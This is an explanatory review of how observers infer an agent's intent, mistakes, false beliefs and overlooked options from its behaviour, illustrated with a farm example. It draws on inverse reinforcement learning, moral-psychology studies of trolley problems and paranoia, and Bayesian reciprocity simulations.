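In the experiment with the hidden carts, the agent had information that the participants lacked, so the participants could learn from its actions. A can learn from B's actions in the same way. If A has good reason to trust B and finds B's tracks through the crop, A can infer that a tree may have fallen across the way round.

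Economists build this possibility into their noise term. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two fields and show that they use nearly the same formula but interpret it differently. In the economists' version, the agent never errs. It always takes the action with the highest value of

Q(action) + hidden part(action)

where the agent knows the hidden part and the observer doesn't. If the hidden parts are independent draws from a certain bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution) with scale σ, the choices look random from outside, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/σ). This is the Boltzmann rule with a beta of 1/σ.

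With a beta of 1, a benign B drives through the crop on 12% of days. On the usual reading, these are B's mistakes. On the economists' reading, each time B had a good reason that A couldn't see, such as a child playing on the other track. A assigns the same probability to hostility on both readings. But on the economists' reading, a benign B damaged the crop on purpose, so A can't conclude that the damage was an accident just because B isn't hostile.

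### Wrong about what the controls do

B can also know every fact about the field and still be wrong about what its own actions will do. Suppose B borrows a tractor that turns less sharply than its own. At the fork, B turns the wheel as it meant to, and the tractor runs into the crop. This isn't a slip, and B is likely to do it again.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer a person's false beliefs from their behaviour. Their method estimates the dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) that the person seems to have in mind. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational given those imagined dynamics, even if the results in the real world are terrible.

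First, the observer watches the person do tasks whose rewards it already knows. It then searches for a set of action values and a set of imagined dynamics that together minimise

−log P(observed actions | action values) + (ρ/2) × (inconsistency)²

The first term is small when the action values explain what the person did. The inconsistency is the gap between those action values and the ones a person would calculate from the known rewards and the imagined dynamics. The full formula squares this gap and adds it up over states, actions and tasks, and the constant ρ sets how heavily it counts. Once the observer has estimated the imagined dynamics, it can use them in ordinary IRL to infer the rewards in a new task.

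One known task isn't enough, because if A had only watched B drive to the gate, A could explain any driving by supposing that B thinks every turn of the wheel leads there. Watching B head for several destinations rules out such explanations. Reddy and colleagues also tried a second restriction, which assumes that the person expects each action to do what some available action really does, as if they had mixed up the buttons.

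In one simulation, users moved around a 7-by-7 grid with buttons that did not do what they expected. The method estimated their beliefs about the buttons more accurately when it had more training tasks, and the estimation was much easier when the buttons were scrambled in the same way everywhere on the grid. In another simulation, the user steered an object as if inertia didn't exist, and the method recovered that belief.

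The test closest to A's problem was to infer unknown rewards from a misguided user on the grid. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the controls, failed. The same method recovered accurate rewards when the user's imagined dynamics were learned first. Learning the rewards and the imagined dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics first.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, and they crashed often. The researchers used the method to test 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game. They used this result to build an assistant, which worked out where the player expected each key press to take the craft and then chose the action that would actually take it there. With the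 assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both).

The players' ratings show how an action can differ from what the player intended. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 without help to 5.25 with it. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change.

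The study doesn't prove that players held false beliefs about the game's speed. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions might play much the same way, and the assistant slowed the craft by 30% on average, which could help any player. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version. The researchers also knew what the players wanted, so only their simulations show that the method can recover unknown rewards.

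A could use B's own land for this, as it could for measuring beta. If B also flattens its own crop at left-hand forks, A has an explanation for the damage that doesn't depend on what B thinks of A.

### Learning the goal and the imagined world together

Often the observer has no tasks with known rewards and has to estimate the agent's rewards and beliefs from the same behaviour. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) does this for agents that see only part of their surroundings. It infers both the agent's rewards and the rules the agent assumes the world follows, whereas earlier work had usually taken one of the two as given. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous tasks such as steering. The researchers train agents to act optimally under many assumptions about the task, then look for the assumptions and rewards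 that best explain the observed behaviour. The method recovered the correct values for a simulated agent.

This success doesn't settle B's case. The simulated agent planned optimally for the world it assumed, as the method requires, and the researchers could check the answer. A would have to estimate both B's goal and B's beliefs about the field from a few drives, and a benign B who thinks the crop is gone can leave the same tracks as a hostile B who knows it is there.

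Mistakes about beliefs also affect conclusions about goals. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how this happens when an observer learns from people's comparisons. An inexact model of how the world changes produces wrong beliefs about the state, which distort the description of what happened and, in turn, the learned reward.

The people whose judgments an observer learns from can be mistaken as well. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who evaluates an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. The model treats the person's evaluation as an average over everything that might have happened, weighted by how probable the person thinks it is:

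evaluation = sum of P(course of events | what the person saw) × value of that course of events

If another neighbour sees only the healthy plants at the near edge of A's field and praises B's driving, A should not conclude that this neighbour approves of flattened crops.

### Options that never came to mind

B may have no false beliefs about the crop or the tractor but not know that there is a way round. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but its wrapping is dull and the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

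The robot puts the wrong list of options into the Boltzmann formula, so it treats every option the person never considered as one they rejected.

If a benign B doesn't know about the way round, A can still expect it to take the least harmful route it does know. A can't expect this if B falsely believes the crop is gone, because B then has no reason to avoid the middle of the field.

Suppose B knows of two tracks, one across a corner of the crop and one through the middle. A benign B loses 2 by taking the corner and 6 by taking the middle, while a hostile B gains the same amounts. B takes the corner. A knows about the corner and the way round, but not the track through the middle. Beta is 1 and the prior is 5%.

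| Options the observer thinks B considered | Probability that B is hostile |
|---|---|
| corner, middle (correct) | 0.1% |
| way round, corner | 28% |
| way round, corner, middle | 0.8% |

Given the correct list of B's options, the tracks are strong evidence of goodwill, because B passed up a chance to do three times as much damage, but given A's list they are evidence of malice. A longer list corrects most of A's error, even though it wrongly includes the way round.

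Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They generated lists of possible demonstrations on four 20-by-20 grids, gave the simulated person one list and the robot another, and measured the robot's regret relative to a robot with the correct list. They ran 24 tests for each type of mismatch. The median regret was zero for every type, so a wrong list often did no harm. The worst type was A's situation, in which each list had options the other lacked and the robot's included a better one. Its mean regret was 2.06 and its highest was 24.7. When the robot's list had a better option but also included everything on the person's list, the mean was 0.23.

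In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. For example, it inferred that someone who had done their best to avoid lava was trying to walk through as much of it as possible.

The researchers therefore suggest giving the robot a long list if the right one is unknown. However, they chose most of the lists at random, and they point out that real people's lists are not random. In one test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava. The robot's list differed only in including that path, but the robot's inferences were still poor. A long list protects A best when it includes the worse things B could have done.

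Inattention can remove an option just as ignorance can. *Robots That Know What to Ask* assumes that a person's reward function stays the same when the robot draws their attention to something they had neglected, so the robot attributes any change in their behaviour to attention rather than to a change in what they want. A could make the same assumption about B after pointing out the way round, but a hostile B might also change its route because it now knows that A is watching.

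## How well do these models match the judgments people make?

People's guesses about goals matched the planning models well in Alanqary and colleagues' puzzles and in Baker and colleagues' food-truck scenes, but nobody was harmed in those scenes. In studies of harm, people also judge whether the agent meant it. Their answers give some idea of how much malice they expect before they see anything and how much error they allow for.

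### A goal is not yet an intention

When B gives in to temptation at the fork, the damage is neither an accident nor B's aim. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives a definition that separates what an agent intends from what it merely foresees.

They draw the agent's decision as an influence diagram, a network with a node for each choice, each event that the choice affects, and each gain or loss to the agent. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. From that policy the observer works out the best outcome the agent could foresee:

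foreseen outcome = the outcome with the highest value of utility × P(outcome | best policy)

The intention is a set of nodes from the diagram that meets three conditions:

1. Each node has the value it takes in the foreseen outcome.
2. Without these nodes, the agent's best policy would be different.
3. No smaller set of nodes would pass the same test.

Suppose driving through the crop saves B effort worth 1.5, and B cares a little about A, so it counts the damage as a loss of only 1. B drives through, and would still do so if the crop were missing from the diagram, so the damage is a side effect. Now suppose B is hostile and both routes take the same effort. Without the crop, B would have no reason to leave its usual way round, so B intends the damage. If a hostile B also saves effort by driving through, either reason is enough on its own. B would change its route only if both were removed,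 so B intends both the damage and the saving.

The researchers use the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in moral psychology, as their example. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. If that one person were missing from the diagram, the bystander would still throw the switch, so the death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. The bystander now intends the trolley to hit that person, because this is needed to save the five, but still doesn't intend the death. This may explain why people find throwing the switch less acceptable in the loop version, although the same number of people die and are saved in both.

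The definition applies to whole plans. If B turns onto the track towards the crop but intends to turn off at a second fork, A should judge B by where the whole plan leads.

However, the method doesn't allow for slips. Noise affects only how much the agent values each outcome. When the observer doesn't know what the agent wants, the method draws possible desires at random, works out the best plan for each, and discards every case in which the plan doesn't match the observed act. It therefore discards the case in which B meant to go round the crop but swerved into it.

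### How much malice do people expect?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 versions of the side-track story. In each version, a man called Hank threw the switch, and each track held either his brother or one, two or five strangers. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save the people on the main track.

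In the model, the value that Hank puts on the people on a track is

value = number of people × k × random factor

where k is 1 if Hank wants them to live and −1 if he wants them dead. The settings used to match people's answers gave a 10% chance that Hank wants as many deaths as possible. Otherwise, there was a 5% chance for each track, separately, that he wants the people on it dead. Together these make a prior of 14.5% that he wants the deaths on the side track, about three times the 5% that A assumes for hostile neighbours.

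The noise comes from the random factor. If this factor follows an exponential distribution, a well-meaning Hank saves five strangers rather than one with probability 5/6. This matches Luce's ratio rule when the strength of each option is the number of people saved. The observer therefore expects a well-meaning person to make the worse choice one time in six. The researchers assumed this level of noise and did not estimate it from the judgments.

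People may also put their families first. The model gives a 55% chance that Hank follows such a norm, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers. With these settings, and ignoring a small cost for acting at all, the formulas give the following probabilities.

| Hank saves | Hank kills | Probability that he intended the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| five strangers | one stranger | 8% |
| one stranger | one stranger | 19% |
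| one stranger | two strangers | 29% |
| his brother | two strangers | 12% |
| one stranger | five strangers | 49% |

The brother more than halves the suspicion because he gives Hank a good reason to throw the switch. A would likewise be less suspicious of a neighbour who drove through the crop with a sick child in the car, if A had thought of that reason.

Overall, the model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.97. A version with three adjustable settings instead of five, and a 15% prior probability that Hank wants as many deaths as possible, still reached 0.95. But the researchers measured the fit on the same answers they used to choose the settings, so the 14.5% is a rough indication of how suspicious people are.

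The model also estimates how likely people are to call the act permissible. It gives 80% of the weight to the inferred intention and the rest to the number of lives saved and lost. If only intention counted, approval would fall to 50% when the probability of intended harm reached 30%. People therefore seem to start condemning an act well before they think the agent probably meant the harm.

### The presumption of good intentions

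Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested the starting assumption directly in *Presumed Innocent?*. They propose that people have a good intention prior, meaning that when an act has one good effect and one bad one, observers presume the agent intended the good effect unless they learn otherwise.

Their first experiment used the standard trolley story and included 169 adults in the analysis. One group learned nothing about Hank's aim, another read that he meant to save the five people, and a third read that he meant to kill the one. All participants then chose which of these two aims was his reason for throwing the switch.

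| What participants read about Hank's aim | Said he meant to save, five saved and one killed | Said he meant to save, one saved and five killed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 98.3% | 94.7% |
| he meant to save | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| he meant to kill | 32.7% | 17.5% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, with 165 adults, which addressed an objection to the standard story. In that story, throwing the switch is evidence of goodwill, because a man who wanted deaths could have let the trolley run over the five. In the second experiment, throwing the switch increased the number of deaths, yet nearly everyone who read nothing about Hank's aim still thought he meant to save the one.

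These percentages count people and don't measure how sure each person was. Someone who is 51% sure that Hank meant well gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. But with the noise in the 2015 model, a Hank who wants deaths is five times as likely to send the trolley towards five people as a Hank who wants to save lives. Anyone who still thinks he probably meant well must therefore have started with a probability of malice below one in six. The 14.5% prior is just below that limit.

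Participants' answers about permissibility provide another check. The 2015 settings predict that 81% of people will approve when Hank saves five and kills one, and 22% when he saves one and kills five. Among participants who read nothing about his aim, 72% and 30% approved. Most of those who disapproved in the second case still thought he had meant well.

Children seem to make the same presumption. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie told 133 preschoolers about a girl who puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies, so the squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. When the children heard nothing about her aim, 66% said she hadn't made that child sad on purpose. The figure was 60% when they heard her aim was good and 14% when they heard it was bad.

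In Bayes' rule, the presumption belongs in the prior, P(goal | environment), because it depends on what else the act achieves. At the original fork, both routes take the same time, so driving through has no good effect that A could see as B's aim. If the track is a shortcut, A can suppose that B wanted to save time. But the experiments used morally good effects, such as saving a life, and people may be less charitable when the effect is B's own convenience.

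Some findings seem to conflict with a presumption of good intent. When people don't know whether an agent was involved, they are quicker to suspect one behind a bad outcome than behind a good one. Someone might therefore blame a driver for damage that a storm did, and still presume that the driver meant well after finding out who the driver was. People are also more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad and the agent has said he doesn't care about it. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie reply that this statement is evidence of the agent's attitude, whereas the presumption applies when there is no such evidence. They also note that their participants mostly came from stable, nonviolent homes, and that people who experience more deliberate harm may be less likely to presume good intent.

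### Suspicion in the dictator game

Paranoia, an unfounded belief that others intend harm, varies widely among people with no psychiatric diagnosis. Researchers can use this variation to study which part of the calculation of intent differs between trusting and suspicious people.

In a dictator game, one player (the dictator) decides how to split some money and the other has to accept. A dictator who keeps everything may want the money or may want the other player to go without. In *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, Raihani and Bell (2017) asked 2,397 people to rate the dictator's motives from 1 to 100. The average rating was 72.5 for self-interest and 20.5 for harmful intent. More paranoid people gave higher ratings for harmful intent but not for self-interest, even when they were only watching.

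Barnby, Deeley and colleagues (2020), in *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, extended the game to 18 rounds, with each participant playing six rounds against each of three partners. The fair partner always took half of the participant's ten pence, the unfair partner always took all of it, and the third took half or all with equal probability. In the first of two studies, participants rated the unfair partner's harmful intent at 54 on average and the fair partner's at 24.

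Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, then fitted a Bayesian model to the ratings of 1,754 participants from these studies. The model places each partner on a grid with nine levels of harmful intent (HI) and nine of self-interest (SI). A participant starts with a prior over the grid. Each prior has a peak, which is the level the participant thinks most likely, and a spread, which represents how unsure the participant is. The participant also has a general map, π_gen, of how likely a partner with given motives is to return each amount r. One more parameter, policy uncertainty (u), flattens the map:

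P(r | HI, SI) ∝ π_gen(r | HI, SI)^(1/u) + a small constant

After each round, the participant uses this probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. When a new partner arrives, the participant's prior shifts partway towards what they concluded about the previous partner.

Increasing policy uncertainty, u, has the same effect as lowering beta. Raising exp(β × Q) to the power 1/u gives exp(β × Q/u), so doubling u halves the effective beta. The earlier likelihood ratio of 19 for one drive through the crop holds when u is 1, but falls to 4.4 when u is 2 and 2.1 when u is 4.

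More paranoid participants had higher policy uncertainty (a regression coefficient of 0.09). They were also less sure at the start about harmful intent (0.04) and self-interest (0.03), but these links were weaker. When the researchers considered all the parameters together, paranoia remained linked only to policy uncertainty and to a higher starting belief in harmful intent.

Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022), in *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, ran a follow-up with 693 people and a single partner for 20 rounds. The partner was fair or unfair 80% of the time and switched to the opposite after ten rounds. The new model estimated each participant's map from their ratings:

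P(unfair split | HI, SI) = logistic(w0 + w_HI × (HI − 5) + w_SI × (SI − 5))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The weights w_HI and w_SI represent how strongly the participant thinks each motive affects the partner's choices.

Paranoia was again associated with higher policy uncertainty (0.17) and a stronger prior on harmful intent (0.16), but not with a stronger prior on self-interest. It was also associated with a higher w_SI (0.15). A participant with a high w_SI attributes a change in the partner's behaviour mainly to a change in self-interest, so their belief about harmful intent changes little. Consistent with this, more paranoid participants changed their ratings of harmful intent less after the partner switched.

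### Why more noise can go with more suspicion

These results look odd at first, because policy uncertainty on its own should make people less paranoid. If paranoid people think that others' actions are a poor guide to their motives, they should learn little from one unfair split. With a prior of 5%, one drive through the crop raises A's probability of hostility to 50% when u is 1, but only to 10% when u is 4.

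It has the opposite effect on someone who starts out suspicious, because it also weakens evidence of goodwill. Suppose A initially thinks B is as likely to be hostile as benign, and B then goes around the crop every day.

| Trips round the crop | Hostile, if u is 1 | Hostile, if u is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 10% |

An observer with low policy uncertainty drops the suspicion after one harmless trip, while one with high uncertainty is still somewhat suspicious after three. Barnby and colleagues therefore predict that more paranoid people will take longer to judge a partner but may eventually reach the same conclusions as everyone else.

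The 2022 model adds another mechanism, because it applies the uncertainty to the belief itself after the update:

belief behind the rating ∝ belief(HI, SI)^(1/u) + a small constant

This moves every belief towards equal probability for each possible goal. With two possible goals and a u of 4, a 5% belief in hostility becomes 32% and a 95% belief becomes 68%. Someone with good reason to think a partner harmless would therefore sound suspicious just because they were unsure.

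Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. The rating sliders started at 50, and most people rated harmful intent below that and self-interest above it. Participants who answered at random, or barely moved the sliders, would therefore appear to see more harmful intent and less self-interest than others did. Barnby and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate participants' own noise from the noise they expect in partners. Carelessness is unlikely to explain everything, since it should also have lowered paranoid participants' ratings of self-interest, which the behavioural studies did not find. The follow-up also took account of reasoning ability and understanding of the task. Still, the fitted value of u can't be read purely as a measure of how often people expect others to err.

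### What the game leaves out

A partner who takes all ten pence does so deliberately, and the participant has to decide between malice and greed, with no option to answer that it was a slip or a false belief. Greed in the game corresponds to a B who takes the shortcut and accepts the damage, so the results bear on how people distinguish harm as an aim from harm as a side effect. They are much weaker evidence about accidents. The model does allow for unfair splits that don't reflect the partner's motives, but only through u, which applies equally to every round, so a participant can't use it to conclude that one split was a mistake and another was not.

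An earlier study by Freeman and colleagues, described by Raihani and Bell, did make the comparison. Freeman and colleagues gave people one story about intentional harm and another about unintentional harm with the same consequences. More paranoid people saw more intent and blame than others in the unintentional story, but less in the intentional one. Freeman and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggested that stories about other people might not engage paranoid concerns. But high policy uncertainty would produce the same result, because an observer who gives little weight to the evidence will judge the two cases more alike. If A were such an observer, A would be too hard on a neighbour who skidded and too easy on one who steered straight for the crop.

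### Language models as judges

Tests of language models have mostly examined how an agent causes harm. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) compares diverting a trolley with a switch to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The models accepted the switch more readily than the push, as people usually do. *CORDA* (2026) asks models to apply a stated ranking of moral principles. The models followed the ranking more readily when a lever caused the harm than when they had to endorse a transplant that harmed someone more directly.

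In both of these tests the agent acts deliberately, so a model could pass them and still confuse a slip with malice. Agreement with people on familiar cases also may not carry over to new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models, all well behind today's best, matched human moral judgments on a set of 30 scenarios but diverged after small changes in wording. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about the same. Descriptions of an accident and an attack can also differ by a single word, such as whether B "knew" or "thought" that the field was empty.

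## What happens when agents treat each other according to these inferences?

A's wrong opinion of B harms B only when A acts on it. Suppose B also has a crop, on A's way to market, and A drives through it because A has wrongly decided that B is a bad neighbour. B now has to judge whether A did the damage by accident or on purpose. One misreading can start a feud between two neighbours who both meant well, depending on what each assumes about the other's mistakes.

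### A player that helps its own kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, study such exchanges with a simulated player called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It infers what its partners value and treats them accordingly. With two players, its utility is

utility of A = payoff to A + payoff to B × P(B is a reciprocator)

A counts B's payoff as fully as its own if it is sure that B is a reciprocator too, and ignores B's payoff if it is sure that B isn't one. The two other main types are a selfish player, which counts only its own payoff, and an altruist, which counts everyone's payoff equally whatever they do. None of the three types wants harm for its own sake, so the worst A can conclude about B is that B doesn't care about the crop.

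Each player takes the action with the highest utility, except that with probability ε it slips and takes a different one. Partners see what a player did but not what it intended. After each action, A updates its opinion of B:

P(type of B | action) ∝ P(action | type of B, B's beliefs about A) × P(type of B)

To get the first term, A works out what each type would have done. That action gets a probability of 1 − ε, and each other action gets ε/n, where n is the number of actions. This is close to the epsilon-greedy rule. (As printed, the probabilities add up to slightly less than 1. With two actions, giving the other one ε instead of ε/2 would correct this and lower the 96% in the next example to 93%.)

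In the paper's simplest game, a player can give up 1 unit so that a partner gains 3. The field example fits this game if going round takes the driver 1 unit of extra effort and saves the crop's owner 3. A reciprocator then goes round if 3 × P(the owner is a reciprocator) is more than 1, which means the probability must be above one third. It starts with this probability at 50% and divides the rest equally among the other types, so it goes round at first.

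### One drive through the crop

Suppose B makes the first trip and drives through A's crop. Epsilon is 0.025, the base rate in the simulations. A reciprocator or an altruist would have gone round, so if B is either of these, B must have made a mistake.

| B's type | Prior | Chance of driving through | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 50% | 1.25% | 0.0063 | 2.5% |
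| Altruist | 25% | 1.25% | 0.0031 | 1.2% |
| Selfish | 25% | 97.5% | 0.2438 | 96.3% |

Saving B's crop is now worth only 3 × 0.025, or about 0.07, to A, which is less than the effort of going round, so A drives through the crop on the next trip. A does this because it now gives almost no weight to B's payoff, not because it follows a rule about revenge.

If A had driven through B's crop first, a reciprocator B would have had good reason to think A selfish and would have driven through A's crop in return. Only an altruist would still have gone round. With the same prior and the same damage, A's probability that B is selfish would rise only from 25% to 33%, and its probability that B is a reciprocator would rise from 50% to 66%, so A would go round B's crop next time.

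### What B thinks that A thinks

B may therefore have caused the damage because it is selfish, because it slipped, or because it is a reciprocator that distrusts A. To weigh the last explanation, A has to know what B believes about A. But B's beliefs about A depend on how B interpreted A's earlier actions, which depends on what B thought A believed about B, and so on without end.

Programs usually stop this regress after a fixed number of levels. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that the resulting beliefs can be unstable and that the number of models grows exponentially with the number of levels. Instead, they have A assume that B's beliefs about A are those of an outsider who saw exactly the events that A and B both saw. A can compute these beliefs directly, without first working out what B thinks A thinks.

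With more neighbours, A keeps one set of beliefs for each group that witnessed the same events. If everyone sees everything, A needs only one set. If all events are private, the number of sets grows only in proportion to the number of players. Between these extremes, A may need a set for every possible group, which means up to 1,024 sets with ten players.

The shortcut lets two reciprocators recover from an accident. Suppose B means to go round A's crop but slips into it, and A drives through B's crop in return. B knows that A saw the damage but couldn't see B's intention, so B puts the probability that A is selfish at only 33% and goes round on the next trip. Because a selfish B would be very unlikely to do that, A's beliefs about B return exactly to the prior, and A goes round again too.

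Two players using tit-for-tat, a rule that copies the partner's last action, would not recover this way. If they took turns, they would keep retaliating against each other until another mistake happened to end the cycle.

A reciprocator also forgives a slip more readily after a good record. When B first drives through the crop, A's probability that B is selfish is 96% if B has never gone round, 25% if it has gone round once, and 0.4% if it has gone round twice. A slip on the first trip therefore starts a round of retaliation, while the same slip on the third trip doesn't.

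This forgiveness has a drawback that doesn't show up with the three types. If B alternates between going round and driving through, the evidence cancels out, as it does with a fixed beta, and A keeps going round B's crop indefinitely while B damages A's crop half the time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but this holds only if the observer's list of types includes those that might try to fake it. In their simulations, the reciprocator's prior covers every type in the tournament, but a real A wouldn't have a complete list.

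### When A only thinks it saw B do it

Suppose instead that B went around the crop, but A finds someone else's tracks in it and thinks they are B's. A's first inference is the same as if B had really slipped. The next table shows what happens in both cases.

| | B slips into A's crop | B goes round, but A thinks B drove through |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability that B is selfish | 96% | 96% |
| A's next trip | through | through |
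| B's probability that A is selfish | 33% | 96% |
| B's next trip | round | through |
| A's probability that B is selfish | 25% | over 99.9% |

B can see why A retaliated after the slip, because both neighbours know about the damage. After the misperception, however, B believes that A saw it go round. A reciprocator who had seen that would have returned the favour, so B concludes that A is selfish and stops helping.

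A then makes the matching mistake. A thinks its own drive through B's crop was obviously retaliation, which a reciprocator would have understood and forgiven. When B doesn't forgive it, A becomes almost certain that B is selfish. Each reasons correctly from a record of events that it wrongly believes the other shares, so the shortcut that ended the feud after a slip now prolongs it.

The model has a term for slips but not for misperceptions. A could allow for misperception by keeping some probability that the tracks weren't B's, or that B saw something different from what A saw. But A would then have to consider several possible histories for each neighbour, which is the work the shortcut was saving it.

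### Which types survive?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the reciprocator in randomly generated games. In each game, one player can do nothing or give up some amount, possibly zero, so that another player gains more than that amount. The options and payoffs change every time, so a player can't rely on a rule such as "copy the last action".

A simulation of ten players shows which types succeed. At each step, one player either copies the type of a player in the population, favoring types that earned more, or occasionally switches to a random type. Repeating this over many steps gives each type's long-run share of the population.

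In the first tests, pairs played repeatedly and only the two players saw what happened. With an error rate of 0.025, selfish players were the most common type when each pair played fewer than three games, and reciprocators were the most common from three games on. When each pair played nine games, reciprocators did better than selfish players as long as the error rate was below 0.3. At higher error rates, reciprocators needed more games with each partner to do better, because each action revealed less about the partner's type.

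Reciprocators recognised selfish partners quickly, often within a few games. They took longer to tell an altruist from another reciprocator, since both start by helping.

The researchers then compared the reciprocator with well-known fixed rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down once the error rate passed 0.1, while reciprocators still did best at two to three times that rate. One of the fixed rules, generous tit-for-tat, forgives about two thirds of defections, whoever commits them. A reciprocator forgives according to the partner's record, so it can be more lenient with a good partner than with a bad one.

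In another set of tests, no pair met more than once, so players could cooperate only through reputation, by watching how their future partners treated others. When every action was public, altruists were easier to recognise because they kept helping players whom everyone knew to be selfish. Cooperation survived slip rates above 0.20, although higher rates required more actions to be public. But when players misperceived actions at a rate of 0.075 or more, selfish players took over even with every action public.

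If each of the nine other players independently misperceives an action at a rate of 0.075, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them gets it wrong and starts to disagree with the rest. A slip by the actor gives everyone the same misleading evidence, no matter how often slips happen. According to Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, cooperation through reputation works only when people agree on who is good.

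Players can also misperceive what an action costs. In *The evolution of reciprocity based on welfare tradeoff ratios*, Qi, Wang and Powell simulate players who infer a partner's welfare tradeoff ratio, which is how much the partner values the player's welfare relative to its own. Each choice shows only whether this ratio is above or below some threshold. For example, a partner who gives up $3 so the player gains $6 must value the player's welfare at least half as much as its own.

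If the two players see slightly different payoffs, they calculate different thresholds for helping. Suppose B values A's welfare exactly as much as its own, a ratio of 1. B thinks helping requires a ratio of at least 1.2, so it declines. A thinks a ratio of 0.8 would have been enough and concludes that B cares too little.

In Qi and colleagues' simulations, tit-for-tat did well when everyone saw the true payoffs, and a Bayesian player could do no better. When players made independent errors in perceiving the payoffs, tit-for-tat players could not cooperate well with one another. Generous tit-for-tat cooperated better but was more vulnerable to players who always defect. The Bayesian player remained successful because it combined evidence from many rounds and leaned slightly towards generosity, so one misread choice had less effect. Misperception therefore doesn't always defeat Bayesian players,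 but it is most dangerous when they become nearly certain after one observation and assume that everyone else saw the same thing.

### Who knows the error rate?

In the simulations that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report in the main text, players always know the true rate of slips, because the same ε generates the mistakes and appears in the likelihood. The results therefore show that cooperation can survive a lot of noise when everyone knows how much there is, but they don't show whether it survives when players estimate the noise wrongly.

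A wrong estimate of ε might matter more here than for an observer who only watches, because the shortcut also assumes that all players use the same ε. Suppose each crop is worth 15 instead of 3, so a reciprocator goes round if it thinks the owner is at least 6.7% likely to be a reciprocator. A assumes ε is 0.025, and B assumes it is 0.1. B enters A's crop by mistake on the first trip.

A calculates that B is 2.5% likely to be a reciprocator, so A drives through B's crop. But B, using its own ε, thinks A should have arrived at 9.5% and gone round. B therefore infers from the retaliation that A is 86% likely to be selfish. If both had used an ε of 0.025, B would have put that probability at 33%. Both saw the same events and neither is selfish, but their disagreement about how common accidents are has much the same effect as a misperception.

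### Copying a partner's mistakes

Bayesian tit-for-tat also learns about its partner but doesn't ask what the partner wants. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, describe a player that tries to infer two numbers, p and q. These are the probabilities that the partner cooperates after the player has cooperated and after it has defected. All combinations start out equally likely, and the player updates them with

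P(partner cooperates | p, q) = p × c + q × (1 − c)

where c is the player's own probability of cooperating in the previous round. The player then adopts the most probable p and q as its own strategy for the next round.

The two numbers can represent retaliation, since a partner that retaliates has a high p and a low q. But the formula uses the probability c instead of the action the player took, so the player can't connect a partner's defection with its own defection the round before. If the player usually cooperates, it will treat most retaliation as unprovoked.

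The formula also has no separate term for slips. Suppose B always means to go round but slips on one trip in ten. The player eventually infers that p and q are both 0.9, which correctly describes B's behaviour, and then drives through B's crop on purpose one trip in ten. If A played this way and also slipped on one trip in ten, it would go round only 82% of the time. A Bayesian Reciprocator with the right ε would infer that B means well and go round whenever it didn't slip.

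Patra and colleagues also tried a more generous version, which defects less often than its inferred p and q suggest, and a less cooperative one. The generous version did better when the benefit of cooperation was large relative to its cost, while the less cooperative version outperformed a larger set of fixed strategies. Generosity would partly correct for accidental defections that the strategy copies, but it would equally excuse deliberate ones.

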